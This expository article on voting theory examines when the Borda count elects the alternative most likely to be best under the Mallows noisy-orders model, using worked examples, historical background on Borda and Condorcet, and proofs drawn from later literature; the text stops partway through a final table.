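# When the Borda count is the best rule for finding the top alternative from noisy rankings

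## Noisy rankings, one true best alternative and the voting rules compared

The Borda count is a voting rule for ballots that rank the alternatives. With m alternatives, the one in first place gets m − 1 points, the next gets m − 2, and so on down to zero for the last. The alternative with the most points wins. Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual rankings into a common decision, often judges voting rules by whether they treat voters and candidates fairly. If one alternative really is the best, and voters are trying to identify it but sometimes err, we can also treat a voting rule as a statistical estimator and judge it by how often it finds that alternative. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, calls this the truth-tracking, or epistemic, way of justifying a rule.

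EteRNA, an online game in which players design RNA molecules, is a case of this kind. Thousands of players proposed designs each week, and they voted on which few a laboratory would synthesize. The biochemists wanted a molecule that folds into a stable structure and would use only one design in the end, so the vote needed to select at least one great design. The game led Procaccia, Reddi and Shah to ask, in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives*, how to count such votes. Most of what follows uses a smaller example, in which nineteen judges each rank three designs, a, b and c, and there is money to build one.

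### The noisy orders model

We need assumptions about how the judges' rankings arise to say which design they favor. Suppose the designs have a true ranking by quality, which nobody observes, and the design ranked first is the true best alternative. Before the ballots come in, every possible true ranking is equally likely, so no design starts with an advantage. The judges are equally competent, and given the true ranking, they make their errors independently.

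These assumptions are strong. The Marquis de Condorcet, who founded this approach in 1785, began by assuming voters of "equal insight" who vote honestly and do not influence each other (Barnett's translation, in *The French Connection*). EteRNA itself violated the independence assumption because, as Procaccia and colleagues point out, designs that collected votes early became more visible and so collected still more. The flat prior is easier to accept, and it simplifies the problem. With a flat prior, Bayes' rule makes the probability that a is the best design given the ballots proportional to the probability of the ballots given that a is best.

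In the noisy orders model, a judge compares every pair of designs and gets each comparison right with probability p, where p is between 1/2 and 1. The comparisons may not form a ranking. With three designs, for example, the judge may put a over b, b over c, and c over a. The judge then discards all the comparisons and starts again, repeating this until they are consistent. Statisticians call this the Mallows model.

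Grossi lists the assumptions behind Condorcet's treatment of three or more alternatives and notes that two of them conflict, because a voter's judgments on different pairs cannot be independent if every vote must also be a proper ranking. One solution is to keep independence and accept cyclic votes. The noisy orders model instead uses the restart to ensure that every vote is a ranking, and so gives up independence between pairs.

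The procedure leads to a short formula. Let d be the number of pairs that a vote orders differently from the true ranking (the Kendall tau distance), and let M = m(m − 1)/2 be the number of pairs altogether. A judge produces a given ranking in a single attempt with probability p^(M−d) · (1 − p)^d. Dividing by the constant p^M leaves γ^d, where γ = (1 − p)/p, and so

Pr(vote | true ranking) = γ^d / Z,

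where Z is the sum of γ^d over all possible votes. Z is the same whichever ranking is true. Each further pair in the wrong order multiplies the probability of a vote by γ. When γ is near 1 the votes are almost random, which is the high-noise case; when γ is near 0 almost every judge reports the true ranking.

For three designs with true ranking abc, Z = 1 + 2γ + 2γ² + γ³. If p = 0.6, then γ = 2/3, and the six possible votes have these probabilities:

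| Vote | Pairs in the wrong order | Weight | Probability at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 0 | 1 | 0.284 |
| acb | 1 | γ | 0.189 |
| bac | 1 | γ | 0.189 |
| bca | 2 | γ² | 0.126 |
| cab | 2 | γ² | 0.126 |
| cba | 3 | γ³ | 0.084 |

The correct ranking is the most common vote, but more than seven in ten judges submit a different one. A judge puts the best design first with probability 0.47, second with probability 0.32 and last with probability 0.21. At p = 0.55, the probabilities of the different rankings are even closer to equal. The correct ranking has probability 0.22 and its exact reverse 0.12, while choosing a ranking at random would give each 0.17.

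The probability p describes a judge's comparisons before the restarts, but it is also the probability that the final vote correctly orders two designs that are neighbors in the true ranking. If x and y are neighbors and x is truly better, each vote with x above y can be matched with the vote in which the two have traded places. Any third design is truly better than both or truly worse than both, so the trade leaves the number of errors involving that design unchanged. The only added error is in the order of x and y, so the vote with y above x is γ times as likely as its partner. Therefore x comes out above y with probability 1/(1 + γ), which is p.

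Judges are more likely to order two designs correctly when the designs are further apart in the true ranking. If a design z truly lies between x and y, then swapping x and y in the vote x, z, y also reverses two correct comparisons with z, so the new vote is γ³ times as likely as the original, rather than γ times. In the table above, a ranks above c in the votes abc, acb and bac, whose probabilities add up to about 0.66. With ten designs and the same p of 0.6, the best ranks above the worst with probability of about 0.94. This effect comes entirely from requiring each judge to be consistent. The model doesn't assume that distant designs are easier to tell apart, although one would expect that in reality.

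The restart procedure defines the probabilities of votes and is not a description of how people rank things. With three designs and p = 0.6, a judge starts over only 24 percent of the time, but with ten designs and nearly random comparisons, about one attempt in ten million would succeed. Whether the probabilities are plausible depends on the formula, which makes votes steadily rarer as the number of misordered pairs grows and takes no other feature of the errors into account. Other noise models, which measure the size of an error differently, can favor different rules.

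### The rules, applied to nineteen ballots

Suppose that six of the nineteen judges vote abc, four vote bac, two vote bca, four vote cab, three vote cba and none vote acb. Which design should they build?

Several common voting rules are positional scoring rules, which give each alternative points for its position in each voter's ranking and elect the one with the highest total. Plurality gives one point for first place and none for any other. The k-approval rule, which EteRNA used, gives one point to each of a voter's top k alternatives. The Borda count spaces the points equally, so three designs get 2, 1 and 0.

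Other rules start from the pairwise counts, that is, the number of voters who rank one alternative above another. Ten judges rank a above b and nine rank b above a, so a wins that majority contest by a margin of one. It also beats c by ten to nine. An alternative that beats every other in this way is a Condorcet winner. There need not be one, since majorities can run in a circle even when every single ballot is consistent. The full set of counts is as follows, with each row giving the number of judges who prefer that design to the one in the column:

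| | over a | over b | over c | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| b | 9 | – | 12 | 21 |
| c | 9 | 7 | – | 16 |

Copeland's rule elects the alternative that wins the most majority contests, regardless of the margins. (Grossi subtracts the contests lost from those won, which can change the result only if some contests are tied.) Maximin scores each alternative by its smallest pairwise count, the one against its strongest opponent, and elects the alternative with the highest score. Tideman's simplified version of Dodgson's rule elects the alternative whose majority defeats have the smallest total margin. All three rules elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

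Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking with the fewest disagreements with the voters, counted over all pairs of alternatives and all ballots. The ranking abc has 9 + 9 + 7 = 25 disagreements, because nine judges put b over a, nine put c over a and seven put c over b. Under noisy orders, the probability of a full set of ballots given a true ranking is proportional to γ raised to that ranking's number of disagreements, so the Kemeny ranking is also the most likely true ranking. With three designs there are only six rankings to check, but in general finding the Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. When the task is to pick one alternative, the rule takes the top of the Kemeny ranking.

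| Rule | What the numbers count | a | b | c | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | first places | 6 | 6 | 7 | c |
| 2-approval | first and second places | 14 | 15 | 9 | b |
| Borda | points | 20 | 21 | 16 | b |
| Copeland | majority contests won | 2 | 1 | 0 | a |
| Maximin | smallest pairwise count | 10 | 9 | 7 | a |
| Simplified Dodgson | total margin of defeats (lowest wins) | 0 | 1 | 6 | a |
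| Kemeny | disagreements of the best ranking with that design on top (lowest wins) | 25 | 26 | 31 | a |

Each design wins under some rule. Plurality picks c, which is the hardest to defend because it loses to both others head to head and ten of the nineteen judges ranked it last. The choice between a and b is much less obvious.

The Borda scores in this table are the same numbers as the row sums of the pairwise counts, and this holds for any set of complete rankings. On one ballot, an alternative in position r gets m − r points, and m − r is also the number of alternatives ranked below it. Its points on that ballot therefore count the comparisons it wins there. Summing over the ballots gives the number of times that voters preferred it to something else, which is the sum of its pairwise counts:

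Borda score of a = Σ (m − position of a on ballot i) = Σ n(a, x),

where the first sum runs over the ballots, the second over all the other alternatives x, and n(a, x) is the number of voters who rank a above x.

The Borda count can therefore be computed from the table of pairwise counts alone, even though it scores positions. Plurality requires more information, since two voters with the ballots abc and cba produce the same pairwise table as two voters with bac and cab (one vote each way on every pair), but b has no first places in the first case and one in the second. Under noisy orders, the probability of a set of ballots depends only on the pairwise counts, so once these are known, the first places give no further information about the true ranking.

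The identity also shows where Borda differs from the rules that elect a. Replacing the pairwise counts with margins doubles each score and subtracts a constant, so the winner stays the same. Design a then scores 1 + 1 = 2, and b scores −1 + 5 = 4. Although b loses to a by one vote, it beats c by five, and under Borda the second result outweighs the first. Copeland's rule ignores the size of b's margin over c. Maximin ignores that margin too, because it counts only each design's weakest result, which for b is the one against a. It is hard to tell from the rules themselves whether a large margin over c is any reason to think that b is better than a, and the people who first proposed the rules disagreed about this.

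### Borda, Condorcet and Young

Jean-Charles de Borda, a French mathematician and engineer, proposed his method as a remedy for plurality voting. In *On elections by ballot*, he imagines 21 electors, of whom eight put A first, seven B and six C, and the other thirteen all rank A last. Plurality still elects A. Borda likens B and C to two athletes who wear each other out and then lose to a third, weaker than either. With 3, 2 and 1 points for the three places, A gets 37 points, B 42 and C 47. Borda also proved the row-sum identity, which gives 16, 21 and 26 from the pairwise votes. These totals are each 21 lower because they count last place as zero points instead of one. He justified the equal spacing of points by arguing that a voter who places B between A and C gives us no reason to think B is closer to one than to the other. This argument rests on our ignorance of what the voter meant,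 and it doesn't address how often voters are wrong.

Borda's paper appears in the Paris Academy of Sciences' volume for 1781, but Brian (2008), in *Condorcet and Borda in 1784. Misfits and Documents*, shows from the minutes that Borda read it on 21 July 1784, a week after Condorcet had announced a book on majority decisions. Condorcet, who edited the volumes as permanent secretary, added the paper to the 1781 volume, which was then in press. According to a footnote, Borda had already presented the ideas in 1770, but no historian has found a record of this.

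Condorcet's 1785 *Essai* is about the probability that a group decides correctly. Borda added up votes, whereas Condorcet treated "B is better than A" as a proposition that is true or false, and each vote as fallible evidence for it. He also objected that Borda's method can pass over the Condorcet winner. In an example that Barnett reports, 81 voters prefer A to B by 41 to 40 and A to C by 60 to 21, so A is the Condorcet winner. But B has 39 first places and 31 second places, while A has 31 and 39, so B wins under any scale that gives more points for a first place than for a second. If the votes are noisy evidence, though, a majority of one among 81 voters is weak evidence that A is truly better than B.

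Both works were largely forgotten until the twentieth century. In 1988 the economist H. Peyton Young reconstructed Condorcet's aim in modern statistical terms. *Condorcet's theory of voting* (Young, 1990) restates the view that one choice is objectively best but voters sometimes misperceive it, so a voting rule should choose the alternative most likely to be best. By Condorcet's own standard, Borda's method has a much better defense than the one Borda gave it, because its winner is the alternative most likely to be best when p is close enough to 1/2.

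## The most likely best alternative is not always the top of the most likely ranking

The nineteen judges want to build the best of their three designs, and they gain nothing from ranking the other two correctly. So they want to choose the alternative most likely to be first in the true ranking, given the ballots. A rule is optimal at a given p if it elects such an alternative whatever the ballots are.

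If a is the best design, the true ranking could be abc or acb. Only one of these can be true, so their probabilities add. With the flat prior, Bayes' rule lets us add up the probabilities of the ballots under each ranking instead. Procaccia and colleagues arrive in this way at a sum over all the rankings that begin with a:

Pr(a is best | ballots) ∝ Σ Pr(ballots | R) ∝ Σ γ^D(R),

where R runs over the (m − 1)! rankings with a on top, and D(R) is R's number of disagreements with the ballots. The first step holds for any noise model, and the second is specific to noisy orders.

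For the nineteen judges, abc has 25 disagreements and acb has 30, while bac has 26 and bca 27. Dividing the weights by γ^25 gives 1 + γ⁵ for design a, γ + γ² for design b, and γ⁶ + γ⁷ for design c, which is never the most likely best. At p = 0.55, b is best with probability 44 percent and a with 40 percent. At p = 0.6, a is best with probability 47.4 percent and b with 46.5 percent. So the design they should build depends on how accurate the judges are, and if p is about 0.6 the choice hardly matters.

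Kemeny's rule uses the same likelihoods as the formula above but takes the largest one instead of summing them. It therefore scores each alternative by its likelihood under the most favorable order of the others. The order of the losing alternatives is a nuisance parameter, meaning that it affects the data but isn't what we want to estimate. The sum averages over all these orders, which is correct if the flat prior is right. Someone who rejects the flat prior may prefer the maximum, which doesn't need one, but the maximum is not the probability that the alternative is best.

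The sum is easy to compute for three alternatives. With ten, each alternative's sum has 362,880 terms, one for each ranking that puts it first, and Procaccia and colleagues proved that finding the most likely best alternative is NP-hard in general. A rule like Borda is appealing largely because it avoids this computation, if there are conditions under which it gives the same answer.

### Nakamura's theorem

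No rule can do better on average than electing the most likely best alternative. A rule's chance of success is the probability that the alternative it elects is best, averaged over all possible sets of ballots. Electing the alternative with the highest probability of being best for each set maximizes this average.

A rule that does well on average might still do badly when a particular alternative is best. Nakamura (2015), in *Maximum Likelihood Social Choice Rule*, proved that this can't happen with neutral rules. A rule is neutral if renaming the alternatives on every ballot renames the winner in the same way and changes nothing else. Whichever alternative is truly best, the rule that elects the most likely best alternative has a strictly higher probability of finding it than any neutral rule that sometimes elects a less likely one.

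The theorem doesn't depend on noisy orders. Nakamura assumes that the prior is flat, that voters are independent and have the same error probabilities, and that every vote is possible. The error probabilities also must not depend on the names of the alternatives, so mistaking abc for bac is as likely as mistaking cba for bca. A neutral rule then succeeds equally often whichever alternative is best, because renaming the alternatives turns one case into the other. Its success rate in each case therefore equals its average success rate, and no rule has a higher average than choosing the most likely best alternative. Nakamura instead proves the result by pairing sets of ballots in which two alternatives have swapped names.

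Without neutrality the theorem is false. Nakamura's simplest counterexample is a rule that elects x regardless of the ballots. If x is best, this rule is always right, and no rule that depends on noisy ballots can match that. The other counterexample has two voters, three alternatives and two versions of the Borda count, both of which treat the voters equally. The versions differ only when both voters submit yxz or both submit zxy, in which case one elects the unanimous favorite, y or z, and the other elects x. If x is best, the version that elects x in these cases does better.

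Neither counterexample is a reason to use a rule biased toward x. Such a bias helps when x is best and hurts otherwise, and a flat prior gives no reason to expect x to be best. If the judges did have a reason to favor x beforehand, the prior should reflect it, and then the optimal rule would no longer be neutral.

A neutral rule must also break ties neutrally. Breaking them alphabetically favors a over b because of their names, but following one designated voter's ballot is neutral, though it gives that voter more influence than the others. Nakamura shows that ties can always be broken neutrally. The theorem also implies that the optimal rule is at least as good as adopting any single voter's first choice, which is also a neutral rule.

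### Condorcet's sixty voters

An example of Condorcet's with 60 voters shows how far apart the two answers can be. These are its pairwise counts:

| | over a | over b | over c | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 23 | 29 | 52 |
| b | 37 | – | 29 | 66 |
| c | 31 | 31 | – | 62 |

The Condorcet winner is c, which beats each of the others by 31 to 29. The Borda winner is b, because it beats a by 37 to 23 and loses to c by only two votes.

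To find the most likely best alternative, count the disagreements for each of the six rankings. The ranking cba has 29 + 29 + 23 = 81, the fewest, so it is the Kemeny ranking. All the margins are even, so every other ranking has an even number of disagreements more than this, and the weights are simplest in terms of x = γ²:

| True ranking | Disagreements | Weight | Probability at p = 0.526 | Probability at p = 0.6 |
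|---|---|---|---|---|
| cba | 81 | 1 | 32.8% | 60.7% |
| bca | 83 | x | 26.7% | 27.0% |
| bac | 85 | x² | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| cab | 95 | x⁷ | 7.6% | 0.2% |
| acb | 97 | x⁸ | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| abc | 99 | x⁹ | 5.0% | under 0.1% |

Adding the weights of the two rankings that put each alternative first gives x⁸ + x⁹ for a, x + x² for b and 1 + x⁷ for c. At p = 0.526, b is best with probability 48 percent, c with 40 percent and a with 11 percent. The most likely ranking has c on top, but the next two have b on top, and their combined weight is greater. At p = 0.6, c is best with probability 61 percent and b with 39 percent.

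The most likely best alternative changes where x + x² = 1 + x⁷. Between 0 and 1 this equation has one solution, x ≈ 0.637, which corresponds to γ ≈ 0.798 and p ≈ 0.556. The most likely best alternative is the Borda winner when p is below this value and the Condorcet winner when p is above it. The most likely ranking is cba in both cases. According to Procaccia and colleagues, Young used an example with the same structure to show that the top of the most likely ranking can be the wrong choice when p is near 1/2.

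The 37 votes for b over a are evidence that b is first, even in a contest with c, because both rankings that begin with b put b above a, whereas only one of the two that begin with c does. These votes count heavily against cab, which leaves c with one plausible ranking and b with two. At p = 0.526 the effect is strong enough to reverse the direct comparison, so b is better than c with probability 53 percent even though more voters put c above b. When p is higher, a majority of two is stronger evidence, and the second-best ranking for each alternative matters less. The general proof that comes next shows why high enough noise favors Borda for any set of ballots.

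We can roughly estimate p from the ballots. If cba is the true ranking, the 81 disagreements fit best with a p of about 0.54. Any other true ranking would imply more mistakes and so a lower p. At 0.54, b is still more likely than c to be the best alternative, by about 50 percent to 45. I wouldn't put much weight on this estimate, because it comes from only 60 ballots and is so close to the crossover.

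Whether to maximize the probability of picking the best alternative depends on how much the other alternatives are worth. Nakamura shows that the optimal rule also maximizes expected welfare if all the others are equally bad. This condition matters in the 60-voter example with p = 0.6, where c is the most likely best alternative but has a 12 percent chance of being the worst of the three, compared with 0.3 percent for b. If the best alternative is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0, b has the higher expected value when the middle one is worth more than about 0.65. A laboratory should therefore build c if it can use only the best design, but b if it mainly wants to avoid the worst.

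### The same table with different first places

Here are two sets of 60 ballots that both produce Condorcet's table but differ in their first places:

| Ballots | First places for a, b, c | Plurality winner |
|---|---|---|
| 23 abc, 6 bac, 31 cba | 23, 6, 31 | c |
| 23 acb, 6 bac, 23 bca, 8 cba | 23, 29, 8 | b |

In both sets 23 voters put a over b, 29 put a over c and 29 put b over c. Under noisy orders the likelihoods depend only on these counts, so every probability in the previous table is the same for both sets. Plurality nevertheless elects c from the first set and b from the second. At p = 0.526 c is not the most likely best alternative, and at p = 0.6 b is not. Except at the exact value of p where b and c are tied, plurality fails to elect the most likely best alternative from one of the two sets.

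Borda, Copeland, maximin and Kemeny use only the pairwise counts, so each gives the same answer both times. Borda elects b and the other three elect c whatever p is, but the right answer changes at p = 0.556, so none of them is optimal for this table at every p. A rule that is optimal under noisy orders needs to take p into account.

I chose these ballots to illustrate the rules, and they are not a typical sample from the model. At p = 0.526, sixty ballots would be spread over all six rankings, with an expected eight to twelve votes for each. Anyone who saw 23 voters submit abc and 31 submit its reverse would have good reason to suspect two camps with different opinions rather than one truth and many errors. Under other noise models, first places can carry information that the pairwise table leaves out, and Nakamura gives a condition under which a positional scoring rule is exactly optimal.

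### Ranking accuracy, majority agreement and stability

Several results about Borda concern goals that sound similar to finding the best alternative, such as getting the whole ranking right. Under noisy orders, Kemeny's rule is the most likely to do this at every p, but by this standard a ranking with one mistake at the bottom is no better than a complete reversal. If the goal is to order as many pairs correctly as possible, a different ranking can be best. In the 60-voter example at p = 0.526, b is probably better than c, and both are probably better than a. The ranking with the fewest expected errors is therefore bca, although cba is the most likely to be entirely correct.

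Procaccia and colleagues study how to find the k best alternatives in the right order when the noise is very high. The optimal rule is the Borda count for k = 1, where the goal is to find the top alternative, and Kemeny's rule for k = m, where the goal is to find the full ranking. For values of k in between, the optimal rules are less familiar. The best rule therefore depends on what we want to find, even when the noise is the same.

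Voting rules can also be judged by how well they agree with the majority, without assuming a true ranking. Van Newenhizen (1992), in *The Borda Method Is Most Likely to Respect the Condorcet Principle*, proved that among positional scoring rules the Borda count has the highest probability of ranking a Condorcet winner first. This extends earlier work by Peter Fishburn and William Gehrlein from three candidates to any number. The theorem assumes a uniform or nearly uniform distribution over the possible sets of ballots.

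This is a good argument for Borda over plurality if you have to use a scoring rule and care about majorities. It doesn't support Borda over Copeland or maximin, which elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. It also gives no reason to think that the Condorcet winner is the best alternative. In the 60-voter example, Borda fails by Van Newenhizen's standard because it doesn't elect c, but at any p below 0.556 the alternative it does elect is the one most likely to be best.

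A third standard is stability, meaning that the outcome should stay the same when ballots are randomly changed. Heilman (2022), in *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting*, starts with voters who rank the candidates uniformly at random, so there is no best candidate to find. He then replaces each ballot with a new random ranking with probability ε and studies how often the winner stays the same.

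Heilman conjectures that in large electorates the Borda count is the most stable of the methods that give every candidate the same chance of winning, give every voter only a small influence on the result, and never elect a Condorcet loser (a candidate who loses to each of the others head to head). If a single voter could have a large influence, the most stable method with two candidates would be a dictatorship, since the outcome would depend on only one ballot.

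The ban on Condorcet losers is there to exclude plurality. An older conjecture, Plurality is Stablest, holds that plurality is the most stable method when each voter names one candidate, and without the ban the same would be true for ranked ballots. Heilman proved that Borda and plurality become equally stable as the number of voters grows. Since Borda never elects a Condorcet loser, the older conjecture implies the new one for the same ε.

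In Heilman's simulations with three candidates and ε = 0.1, the winner changed in 20.9 percent of elections under plurality, 21.4 percent under Borda, 21.5 percent under Kemeny and 24.3 percent under Copeland. The gap between Borda and Copeland was wider with less damage. At ε = 0.01, the winner changed in 6.6 percent of elections under Borda and 11.7 percent under Copeland.

*Sharp Hardness for MAX-3-CUT and Quantum MAX-CUT* (Heilman, 2026) proves part of the conjecture by showing that Plurality is Stablest holds for three candidates when the correlation between the original and the damaged ballots is at most 2/5. That correlation is 1 − ε, so for three candidates Borda is the stablest method in its class whenever ε is at least 3/5, which is a lot of damage. For four or more candidates, the question is equivalent to a geometric problem about dividing space into regions, which *On the Propeller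 Conjecture* (Heilman, 2026) lists as open.

Even a complete proof would not show that Borda is good at finding the best alternative. Stability measures whether the winner stays the same after the damage, regardless of whether that winner is the best alternative. Heilman points out that, with two candidates, electing the one with fewer votes is exactly as stable as majority rule. If the voters are right more often than not, that rule usually elects the worse candidate.

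## Why Borda is optimal when the rankings are very noisy

In the 60-voter example, the Borda winner is the alternative most likely to be best whenever p is below about 0.556. Procaccia and colleagues proved that the same happens for any set of ballots when the noise is high enough. For any fixed numbers of voters n and alternatives m, there is a threshold below 1 such that, when γ exceeds it, every alternative most likely to be best is a Borda winner. If only one alternative has the highest Borda score, it is then the most likely to be best.

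### The proof

When γ is close to 1, all true rankings are almost equally likely, and each disagreement with a voter lowers a ranking's probability by about the same small amount. An alternative's chance of being best then depends on the average number of disagreements between the voters and the rankings that put it first. The alternative's Borda score is the only information from the ballots that affects this average.

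Write γ = 1 − ε, so that ε is small when the noise is high. The probability that a is best is proportional to the sum of (1 − ε)^D(R) over the (m − 1)! rankings R that start with a, where D(R) is the number of disagreements between R and the ballots. To first order, (1 − ε)^D is 1 − εD. Let L(a) be the sum divided by (m − 1)!, which is the same number for every alternative. Then

L(a) ≈ 1 − ε · (average of D(R) over the rankings that start with a).

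We can compute this average one pair at a time. Every ranking that starts with a ranks a above every other alternative x, so it disagrees with the n(x, a) voters who prefer x to a. Since n(x, a) = n − n(a, x), these disagreements add up over all x to n(m − 1) − B(a), where B(a) is the Borda score of a.

Now take two other alternatives, x and y. Half of the rankings that start with a put x above y, and these disagree with n(y, x) voters. The other half put y above x and disagree with n(x, y) voters. Every voter is in one group or the other, so the average is n/2 however the vote between x and y went. There are (m − 1)(m − 2)/2 such pairs, and they add the same total for every a. Therefore

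average of D(R) = n(m − 1)(m + 2)/4 − B(a).

The first term doesn't depend on a, so the alternative with the highest Borda score has the lowest average number of disagreements.

For the nineteen judges, the first term is 47.5. The two rankings that start with a have 25 and 30 disagreements, an average of 27.5, which is 47.5 minus a's 20 points. The two that start with b have 26 and 27, an average of 26.5, which is 47.5 minus b's 21 points. Kemeny's rule compares the smaller number from each pair, 25 and 26, and elects a. Borda in effect compares the averages and elects b.

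This is also why b's large margin over c is evidence that b is better than a. A vote for b over c removes one disagreement from every ranking that starts with b, just as a vote for b over a does, so when the noise is high enough, both votes count equally toward b's chance of being first.

We still need to show that the first-order approximation picks the right alternative. Borda scores are whole numbers, so a Borda winner scores at least one point more than any non-winner, and its L is larger by at least ε in the approximation. The approximation error is at most a constant times ε², where the constant depends on n and m, so it cannot reverse the order when ε is small enough.

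The same calculation gives the probabilities themselves. The average Borda score is n(m − 1)/2, and to first order

Pr(a is best | ballots) ≈ (1/m) · (1 + ε · (B(a) − n(m − 1)/2)).

Each Borda point above the average adds ε/m to the probability. The equal spacing of the points follows here from the model, because an alternative wins exactly one more comparison for each place it moves up a ballot. Borda instead justified the equal spacing by our ignorance of what the voter meant.

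### Young's calculation and what the later proof added

Young argued in 1988 that the Borda winner is the most likely best alternative when p is close to 1/2, but he worked through an example rather than giving a general proof. Elkind and Shah, in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, also found a problem with his calculation. Young meant to study true rankings, but he appears to have used a model in which the truth can be cyclic.

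In that model, the truth consists of a separate fact about each pair of alternatives, and before the vote either could be the better one with equal probability. The best alternative is the one that is truly better than each of the others. Since the pairs are independent, the probability that a is best is the product, over all other alternatives x, of

1 / (1 + γ^(margin of a over x)).

This formula doesn't include contests between the other alternatives. When γ = 1 − ε is close to 1, each factor is about 1/2 · (1 + ε · margin/2), so the product is largest for the alternative with the largest sum of margins, which is again the Borda winner.

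If the true comparisons contain a cycle, there may be no best alternative, and with only three alternatives there never is one. For Condorcet's sixty voters at p = 0.526, under this model, b is best with probability 36 percent, c with 30 percent and a with 8 percent. The two cycles account for the remaining 25 percent. If we rule out the cycles, the probabilities become 48, 40 and 11 percent, the same as under noisy orders.

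With three alternatives, the two models always agree in this way. If a is truly better than both b and c, then b and c can be in either order without creating a cycle, so the only possible truths with a on top are the rankings abc and acb. With four alternatives, the three that lose to a can form a cycle among themselves. Young's formula then includes truths that aren't rankings, so its probabilities can differ from those under noisy orders.

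Procaccia and colleagues fix the argument for any number of alternatives by summing only over rankings. In their proof, the contests between the other alternatives cancel to first order instead of dropping out completely.

The theorem also applies to data other than ballots. Its proof uses only the facts that the likelihood of a true ranking is proportional to γ raised to its number of disagreements and that the two counts for each pair add up to the same n. A laboratory could therefore ask n people about each pair of designs, with different people for different pairs, and choose the design that wins the most comparisons. If each answer is independent and correct with probability p, that design is the most likely to be the best when the noise is high enough.

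### Tied Borda scores

The theorem guarantees that every optimal choice is a Borda winner, but when several alternatives tie for the highest score, some of them may not be optimal. Elkind and Shah give an example with three voters, who submit the rankings abcd, dabc and cdba. Alternatives a and d tie with five points each, and b and c have four. These are the numbers of disagreements for the rankings that start with a and with d:

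| First in the true ranking | Disagreements of the six rankings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| a | 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9 | 8.5 |
| d | 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10 | 8.5 |

The averages are equal because the Borda scores are equal. But the numbers for d are more spread out, which favors d because going from 8 disagreements to 7 raises a ranking's weight by more than going from 9 to 10 lowers it. Subtracting a's total weight from d's gives γ⁷(1 − γ)(1 − γ²), which is positive for every γ below 1. So d is more likely than a to be the best at every noise level.

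The difference comes from the contests that canceled in the proof. With d on top, the remaining alternatives have a clear majority order, a over b over c, so some orders of them fit the ballots much better than others. With a on top, the remaining three form a majority cycle, and every order of them fits about equally well. To first order, only the average fit over these orders matters, but the second-order term also depends on how much the fit varies among them.

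Young's formula can break ties differently. In another of Elkind and Shah's examples, with eight voters and four alternatives, a and c tie for the highest Borda score. Near p = 1/2, the most likely best alternative is c if the truth is a ranking, but a if the truth can be cyclic.

Ties make little difference to the chance of success when the noise is high. In the three-voter example, the difference between d and a shrinks in proportion to ε², while the effect of one Borda point shrinks only in proportion to ε. Procaccia and colleagues show that, for high enough noise, every Borda winner is as close to optimal as we like.

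Finding a Borda winner is easy, but when several alternatives tie, it isn't known whether there is a fast way to find the most likely one. Elkind and Shah conjecture that finding it is NP-hard.

### More voters lower the threshold

Elkind and Shah give another reason why, for fixed n and m, the best choice stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. Each alternative's likelihood is a polynomial in γ, and two different polynomials can cross only finitely many times. There are also only finitely many sets of ballots with n voters and m alternatives. So there is a last crossing before γ = 1, and beyond it, for each set of ballots, the order of the alternatives by likelihood no longer changes.

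This argument fails if the number of voters is unlimited. If every ballot in a set occurs k times instead of once, every ranking has k times as many disagreements, and its weight changes from γ^D to (γ^k)^D. Two alternatives that were equally likely at some value of γ are now equally likely at its k-th root, which is closer to 1.

Condorcet's sixty ballots have their crossover at γ ≈ 0.798. Here is what happens if we repeat them:

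| Voters | Crossover in γ | Crossover in p |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.798 | 0.556 |
| 600 | 0.978 | 0.506 |
| 6,000 | 0.998 | 0.5006 |

At p = 0.51, b is the alternative most likely to be best with 60 voters, but c is with 600 voters in the same proportions. Repeating the ballots enough times brings the crossover between b and c as close to p = 1/2 as we like. So no single threshold with γ below 1 works for electorates of every size.

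The same value of p can mean high noise for a small committee and low noise for a large electorate. When p is 0.51, a majority of 31 to 29 is weak evidence, but a majority of 3,100 to 2,900 is strong evidence. The Borda argument for b requires that each disagreement change a ranking's probability only slightly, and that the total effect of all the disagreements also be small.

Repeating ballots keeps the Borda scores in proportion, so the winner's lead grows with the electorate. If the lead stays at one point while the electorate grows, the threshold can move toward 1/2 much faster. For example, if three of twenty voters submit abc, five acb, seven bac and five cba, then a has 23 points, b has 22 and c has 15. The two rankings that start with a both have 27 disagreements with the ballots, while bac has 23 and bca has 33. The rankings that start with b therefore average 28 disagreements, slightly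 more than those that start with a, but bac fits the ballots much better than any other ranking. As a result, b overtakes a once p rises to about 0.52.

In a similar example with a hundred voters, 13 submit abc, 25 acb, 37 bac and 25 cba. The proportions are close to those before, and a again leads b by one point, with 113 to 112. This time b overtakes a at p ≈ 0.5008. With five times as many voters, the crossover value of ε is about 25 times smaller.

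An approximation for three alternatives explains the factor of 25. When ε is small, a remains more likely than b roughly as long as

B(a) − B(b) > ε · (margin between a and c)²/8 − ε · (margin between b and c)²/8.

In both examples, b and c tie, and a beats c by half the number of voters. The right-hand side is then εn²/32, so a one-point lead is enough only when ε is below about 32/n². The votes for a over c add to a's score, but they also help b, because they make the ranking bac fit the ballots well.

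### How far the guarantee reaches

A bound on the error in the first-order approximation shows how noisy the votes must be for the theorem to apply to every possible set of ballots. Let N = n · m(m − 1)/2, the number of ballots times the number of pairs on each, which is the largest possible number of disagreements. Procaccia and colleagues bound the error in (1 − ε)^t by 2^t · ε². Since t is at most N, their proof works for every ε below 2^(−N).

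This bound is very cautious, and a short derivation that isn't in their paper gives a much better one. For any whole number t and any ε between 0 and 1,

1 − tε ≤ (1 − ε)^t ≤ 1 − tε + t(t − 1)ε²/2.

The first inequality holds because (1 − ε)^t is convex in ε, and the second because its third derivative is never positive. Suppose that a has a higher Borda score than b. Using the lower bound for a, the upper bound for b, and t ≤ N, we get

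L(a) − L(b) ≥ ε · (B(a) − B(b)) − ε² · N(N − 1)/2.

The lead B(a) − B(b) is at least 1, so the right-hand side is positive whenever ε is below 2/(N(N − 1)). If the Borda winner leads every other alternative by at least g points, the same argument works whenever ε is below g times this value.

With 10 voters and 10 alternatives, N is 450. The two bounds are then as follows:

| Bound | Largest ε | Largest p |
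|---|---|---|
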